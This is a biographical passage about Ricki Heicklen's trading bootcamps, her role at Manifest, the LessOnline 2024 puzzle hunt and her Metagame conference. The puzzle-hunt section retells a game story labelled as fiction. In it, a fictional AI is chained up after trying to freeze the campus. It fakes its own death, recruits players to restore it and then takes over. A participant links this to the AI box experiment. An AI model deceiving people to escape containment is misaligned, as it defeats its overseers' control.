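Heicklen argues for asking a language model as well, because independent checks work best when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. A model's mistakes resemble a person's, but she thinks two people sitting side by side make mistakes that are more alike. Her example is estimating the average lowest roll of four 20-sided dice. Students can calculate it, simulate it with a line of code, roll real dice a few times, guess, or ask ChatGPT or Claude. The answer is about 4.5. For a quick guess, students can use the fact that four random points divide a range, on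 average, into five equal parts, which puts the lowest roll near 4. If a model answered 10, students would have reason to recheck both its answer and their own.

Even a student who is sure of the answer may want to check the model's answer, because other traders are probably checking it too. But Heicklen discourages people from thinking they need an elaborate AI system to have any advantage. She would rather they look for less competitive markets where they know something unusual. Someone who enjoys reading case law, for instance, might do well at predicting how courts will rule on drug companies.

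### Results

Most paying students are in their twenties and thirties, and many are considering a career change. Almost none have done quantitative trading before. Heicklen used to warn people not to come just to get a job. She has softened on this because several former students have got internships or full-time jobs at trading firms. She admits it is hard to know how much the bootcamp helped, because many of them were well placed to get such jobs anyway.

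Heicklen says she is "not that invested in there being more quantitative traders". The course is meant to teach people what trading is and help them find out whether they like it and could become good at it. She counts it as a success if somebody decides against trading. She also wants students to use a trader's habits elsewhere, such as getting a roughly right answer quickly and asking why an opportunity is still available.

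The course mostly leaves out how to decide the size of a trade. In 2024 she told McKenzie that she struggled to teach this and usually didn't get to the harder parts, even in the ten-day version. She also said that nobody should trade their own money without understanding it. The announcements for that autumn's bootcamps list risk and sizing among the topics, and the courses were longer than two days by then, so she may have found room for more of it. Still, a graduate confident enough to open a brokerage account may not have learned how to size trades to avoid going broke.

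Heicklen has noticed that the strongest programmers and mathematicians in her classes are sometimes weaker at trading. She doesn't think this is true of people in general, and explains it by Berkson's paradox, a false pattern that appears when you look only at a selected group. For example, in a group of 100 people, 40 might have both mathematical skill and a feel for trading, 40 neither, 10 only the mathematical skill, and 10 only the feel for trading. The two abilities go together in the whole group. But if the 40 with neither don't sign up for the class, 80% of the mathematicians who come (40 of 50) have a feel for trading, compared with all ten of the non-mathematicians.

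The explanation is plausible, but it is based on her impression of her students, not on measurements. She also describes many of these students as uncomfortable with trying something before they have the exact answer. That discomfort may be a simpler cause, since it could slow them down in a fast market regardless of how they were selected.

Outsiders have mostly praised the teaching, based on the 2024 interview. Kris, who trained as a trader at SIG, a rival of Jane Street, and writes the newsletter Moontower, called it "instant canon for trader education". Kris normally tells readers to ignore anything called a trader bootcamp but made an exception for Heicklen's. Kris also recognized the games as "classic mock trading", including the rule that forces people to trade and the habit of shouting "out" to cancel orders. Heicklen seems to have contributed more by making these exercises available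 to people outside the firms than by inventing them. One reader shared the interview but warned that most of it would be familiar to people who already followed McKenzie. Anyone who found it too basic might do better with *The Laws of Trading*, a 2019 book.

Kris is well qualified to judge the material but was writing about a conversation, not a class or its students. The other evidence is Heicklen's own recollections and the testimonials she chose for her announcement, such as "glorious, relentless chaos". There are no public figures for how many students found trading jobs, and no tests of their skills before and after the course. The repeated bootcamps and rising price show that people want the course. Heicklen says most of them hear about it from former students, which suggests that the former students enjoyed it.

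### Arbor in 2026

In her second interview with McKenzie, published on July 10, 2025, Heicklen said that online classes and games were one of Arbor's next steps, because people in Europe and people who couldn't take several days off kept asking for them. One idea was a trading game that friends could run on their own computers. Much of the software for this exists, and a public copy of the exchange's code, trading.camp's *Trading Bootcamp Platform!*, is on GitHub. But she was reluctant to teach over Zoom, partly because she loves being in the room and partly because students also learn from the side bets and late conversations between classes.

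The only information about the company in 2026 comes from *Arbor Trading Bootcamp*, an entry in the directory of the trading forum NexusFi. It describes a team of five based in New York, public bootcamps of two to five days for 15 to 30 students, and private bootcamps for companies. The public price is still $2,500, and the entry lists no online course. The forum compiled the entry from public information and lets members suggest corrections, so some details may be out of date.

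## Puzzle hunts, Manifest and Metagame, 2023 to 2026

Besides teaching, Heicklen has run games, talks and parties at Lighthaven's festivals, and in 2025 she organized a conference of her own there.

### Manifest and its markets

Manifest is a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a question. Manifold, a website that lets anybody set up such a market, held the first Manifest in Berkeley on September 22–24, 2023. It drew 250 people, according to Manifest (2024). Manifund, a related organization that funds early-stage projects, co-hosted the second at Lighthaven on June 7–9, 2024.

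Manifold's users bet a virtual currency called mana. Heicklen has created at least 16 markets on the site, including one on whether her conference, Metagame, would take place on September 12–14, 2025. If that market put the chance at 80%, a "yes" share would cost about 0.80 mana and would pay 1 mana if the conference took place on those dates and nothing if it didn't. Someone who thought the chance was 95% would expect to make 0.15 mana on each share. Buying raises the price, so the price tends to move toward what bettors believe. The market had 13 traders and ended at 99%.

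The person who creates a market on Manifold normally decides how it pays out, and may also control the outcome. Heicklen created markets on what she would name her bootcamp business and on whether she would throw a second party of a certain kind in 2024. Anyone betting on these had to consider that she could bet too, the problem she describes in her essay on adverse selection.

Her busiest market asked who would win the "Miss Alignment" costume contest at Manifest 2024. Its 36 traders bet about 425,000, apparently in mana, nearly two thirds of the total for all 16 markets. Six of the others asked who would come to an event or how many people would. These markets fit the view of a regular user who argued in *Manifold Markets isn't very good* that the site is valuable as a weird form of social media but not as an effective way to improve the world.

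Manifest also runs markets on its guests. Its 2025 page lists odds of 100% for the statistician Nate Silver and 0% for Michael Lewis, whose book Heicklen had reviewed.

### Heicklen's part in Manifest

Heicklen led several sessions at Manifest 2024, according to its schedule. On Saturday she ran half an hour of "speed friending" and an evening of lightning talks, where anyone could speak for two minutes on any subject. On Sunday she ran the costume contest, which started with a 30-minute workshop on getting a better costume for the same effort. Contestants then learned the theme and had an hour to make a costume from the supplies on hand. The judging took place at the closing party, which Heicklen hosted with the writer and sex researcher Aella.

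Heicklen was not one of Manifest's organizers. The team page for 2024 lists Rachel Weinberg, Saul Munn and Austin Chen, and the one for 2025 lists David Chee, Weinberg and Chen. Her part in years other than 2024 is less clear. There is no record of her at the first Manifest. In 2025 Metagame was one of the smaller sponsors, and 104 people traded on her market about who would attend. The announcement for the festival of June 12–14, 2026, gives an expected attendance of 500 to 650 and does not mention her (Manifest, 2026).

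### The 2024 puzzle hunt

Her largest project that summer was a puzzle hunt at LessOnline, a festival for rationalist bloggers, on the weekend before Manifest. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, hosted the festival. Heicklen organized the hunt with Rosie Campbell and Phil Parker. Her *Puzzle Hunt Credits* (2024) also lists seven puzzle creators, five writers and five engineers, so it is hard to tell which ideas were hers.

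Players gradually discovered the hunt's story, which a fictional AI, Agendra Gloria Ingram, narrates in *How it all went down*. Lightcone hires Ingram to predict the organization's future. Ingram builds a model of the campus, decides that predictions would be easier if the campus never changed, and starts rebuilding it. In response, the staff remove four miniature buildings from the model and chain it up in an attic. Ingram needs people to put it back together and uses the puzzle hunt to recruit them.

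The first phase used seven large puzzle boards around the campus. Each solution opened a lockbox containing a code that players could scan to reach a LessWrong post. Together, the seven posts directed players to a Saturday night concert, where Heicklen was master of ceremonies, to listen for the words missing from three lines of a song. The words were "all ef", "bet" and "yud", which sound like the Hebrew letters aleph, bet and yud. These letters stand for 1, 2 and 10, which gave the door code 1210.

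The door opened into a bedroom with Ingram's supposed corpse, and from there a secret door led to the attic. A code displayed in the attic let the players into a Lightcone chat channel, where somebody using Heicklen's name had confessed to killing the AI. Since Ingram was apparently dead, restoring the model seemed safe. The players spent the next 19 hours finding the four miniature buildings and solving the puzzles that guarded them. Putting the buildings back released the chains. From a tiny copy of the model at its own center, the players learned that they had to carry it to the middle of the campus. The confession had been fake, and when they carried it there, Ingram took over.

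(Ingram's account calls Heicklen a member of the Lightcone team, but it is fiction and not good evidence that she worked there.)

*(Not) Derailing the LessOnline Puzzle Hunt* is an account by a participant who guessed part of the twist. The participant had solved two puzzles and dropped out for lack of time, then noticed at the concert how many locked boxes there were. This reminded them of the AI box experiment, in which somebody playing an AI tries to persuade a human guard to let it out. The participant printed notes warning the other players not to open any final box and taped one to the table by the lockboxes, but that note was gone by 4 a.m.

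The writer had a spare copy but couldn't tell who had taken the first. Replacing it was the right move in the game if the villain of the story had taken it, but might spoil the weekend for everybody if the organizers had removed it to protect the event. The writer left the spare in their bag. At the recap session they jokingly asked for a prize for having seen the trap. Heicklen answered "Absolutely...not!" and later pointed out that the AI had still won.

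### The summer camps

A summer camp filled the week between LessOnline and Manifest. Manifest's organizers had proposed adding one in 2024, and Lightcone decided to hold LessOnline on the weekend before the camp, according to *Some thoughts on LessOnline*. The first camp, on June 3–7, had a loose program of shared work during the day and talks, karaoke and games at night. Heicklen was considering running a "Trade School", an early name for the trading classes, at the camp.

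The 2025 camp, Arbor Summer Camp, was more structured and was named after Heicklen's company. It ran on June 2–6 with about a dozen parallel "branches", each a bootcamp, workshop or game. These included the trading bootcamp and an exercise in which participants acted out the arrival of transformative AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, held a workshop of about three days. CFAR expected some 300 people at the camp as a whole. In *New CFAR workshop pilot program*, Davis Kingsley (2025) recalls noticing that the camp was looking for sessions and offering to teach a few classes, which grew into the workshop as other instructors joined.

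Heicklen's only documented role at the camp is as one of the three trading instructors, although the name suggests that Arbor ran the whole camp. The 2026 camp, planned for June 8–11, was again called just Summer Camp. In its announcement, Manifest promised shared work and campfire chats, said there might be intensive workshops, and did not mention Arbor.

### Metagame

Metagame was Heicklen's own event, a game-design conference at Lighthaven in September 2025. It had 250 ticketed attendees, ten times as many as a typical bootcamp. About a week later she discussed it with McKenzie in *Narrative, mastery, and character bleed in games, with Ricki Heicklen*.

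She describes it as halfway between a conference and a convention. Industry conferences are expensive, because employers often pay, and people attend them for their careers. Conventions are cheaper and mostly attract hobbyists who want to play all weekend. Heicklen wanted designers to be able to test unfinished games on a couple of hundred willing players.

She also wanted to include many kinds of games. She first defined a game as an immersive experience in which the players' choices and strategies affect the outcome, but this includes real wars and excludes the card game War, where the players have nothing to decide. She settled on anything you can play. The conference attracted people who make board games, crosswords, escape rooms and live role-playing games, among other things.

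The escape room session worked much as Heicklen had hoped. About a dozen amateurs built a room in under two hours on Saturday, mostly from odds and ends she had saved. They couldn't afford a working combination lock, so they drew one on paper, and when a player pressed the right numbers, somebody made a noise and opened the door. On Sunday they tested it on about eight groups, and by the end they had replaced all but one of the puzzles.

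### The Megagame

The whole conference was also a game, the Megagame. Each attendee joined the orange or the purple team on arrival and received a T-shirt, a bandana with a puzzle on it and a bag of game pieces. The map of the venue was the game board, and in many sessions the teams competed for the territory where the session took place. In one side game, each person could make one move for their team on a giant chessboard, without discussing it with anyone.

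Heicklen kept the connection between the sessions and the Megagame simple. The organizers told whoever was running a session how much of an advantage to give one team, and the runner reported which team had won. With no advantage, each side was supposed to have a 50% chance of winning. A small, medium or large advantage meant a 60%, 70% or 80% chance for the favored team. Teams earned advantages by holding neighboring territory and solving the Sudoku puzzles on the roads in between. A team with a large advantage in five sessions still had about a two-thirds chance of losing at least one, so an early lead didn't decide the game.

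Runners couldn't report a tie or award points. Heicklen worried that different runners would give out very different numbers of points, and that a bug in one game might let somebody earn infinitely many. Under her rule, a broken session could at most give one territory to the wrong team.

This helped when McKenzie named the wrong winner of the fantasy role-playing game that decided who got the park. He had built the game for the conference in 25 days, with AI writing most of the text. He announced that purple had won, then discovered the next morning that an orange player had finished 30 minutes earlier. To correct the mistake, the organizers only had to change the color of one territory.

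Other parts of the Megagame went less well. Heicklen expected the 17 Sudoku puzzles to last about a day, but one or two orange players solved them almost immediately. The web team assumed this was a bug and canceled orange's roads before working out what had happened. The answer to the bandana puzzle was "hidden deck", meaning a deck of cards hidden on one of the venue's wooden decks, but nobody found the cards until the organizers revealed the location at the end.

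Heicklen says it is very hard to test a puzzle when all that matters is how quickly the best solver finishes. Suppose one person in 100 can solve a set of Sudokus in minutes. A group of six testers has about a 6% chance of including such a person, while a team of 125 has about a 72% chance. The testers can accurately show how long the puzzles take most people but greatly overestimate how long the team will need.

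The organizers had also hidden each team's headquarters. To find it, four teammates had to combine pieces from their bags, which was meant to encourage people to work together. The four who got there first loved it, but many others never learned it existed and had nowhere to meet their team. McKenzie suggested having everybody find it together at an opening party.

The most controversial part was an election for "Sovereign of Metagame", which helped determine who would play in the final. People stole vote tokens and tricked volunteers at the front desk into handing over pieces. The organizers had encouraged some of this, but Heicklen says some attendees found the result less fair than they wanted and had trouble taking the game seriously afterwards. The simple reporting rule did not help, because the election directly affected the final.

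She also scheduled too many sessions. With 250 attendees and five sessions at a time, she had expected about 50 people at each, but many were resting, solving puzzles or playing games they had started themselves. One of the biggest successes was a 25-foot crossword that cost $15 and took a volunteer 20 minutes to hang along the route to the food trucks. Passersby had filled it all in by the end. McKenzie, who had spent about 300 hours on the role-playing game, thought the crossword had probably got more use.

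Heicklen has a more general worry about teaching with games. A designer can adjust the rules until players learn the intended lesson, but nobody has that control over a real market. A student who makes a lot of play money in one of her games therefore can't conclude that they would do the same with real money. She also suspects that her wish to deliver a clever lesson sometimes makes the game a worse model of the world.

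### Reception and the 2026 edition

Most of the recorded criticism of Metagame comes from Heicklen, who says that she and her team had effectively "playtested running a conference". The published accounts by attendees are favorable, but there are few of them, and McKenzie was a friend and an invited speaker. In *Ozy Maybe At Metagame!*, the blogger Ozy (2026) describes enjoying the 2025 conference a lot and recommends the next one. Ozy's eight-year-old son, who had been asking for a second Metagame since the first, called it "pretty good for people who like games."

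That second edition was scheduled for November 6–8, 2026, in Berkeley. Events for Gamers' *MetaGame 2026* lists tickets at $325 to $425 and again describes the event as both a conference and an immersive game. PocketGamer.biz's *MetaGame Conference 2026* lists it for developers, publishers and investors, so it was reaching the games industry as well as Heicklen's usual circles. These notices all predate the event, and there is no record yet of how it went or what Heicklen did there.
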